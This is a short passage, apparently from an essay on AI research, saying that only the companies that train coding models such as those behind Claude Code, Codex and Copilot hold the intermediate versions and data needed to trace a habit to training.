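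Academic groups can trace a habit to training in small open models. For the models behind Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, only the companies that train them have the intermediate versions and training data needed to do this.
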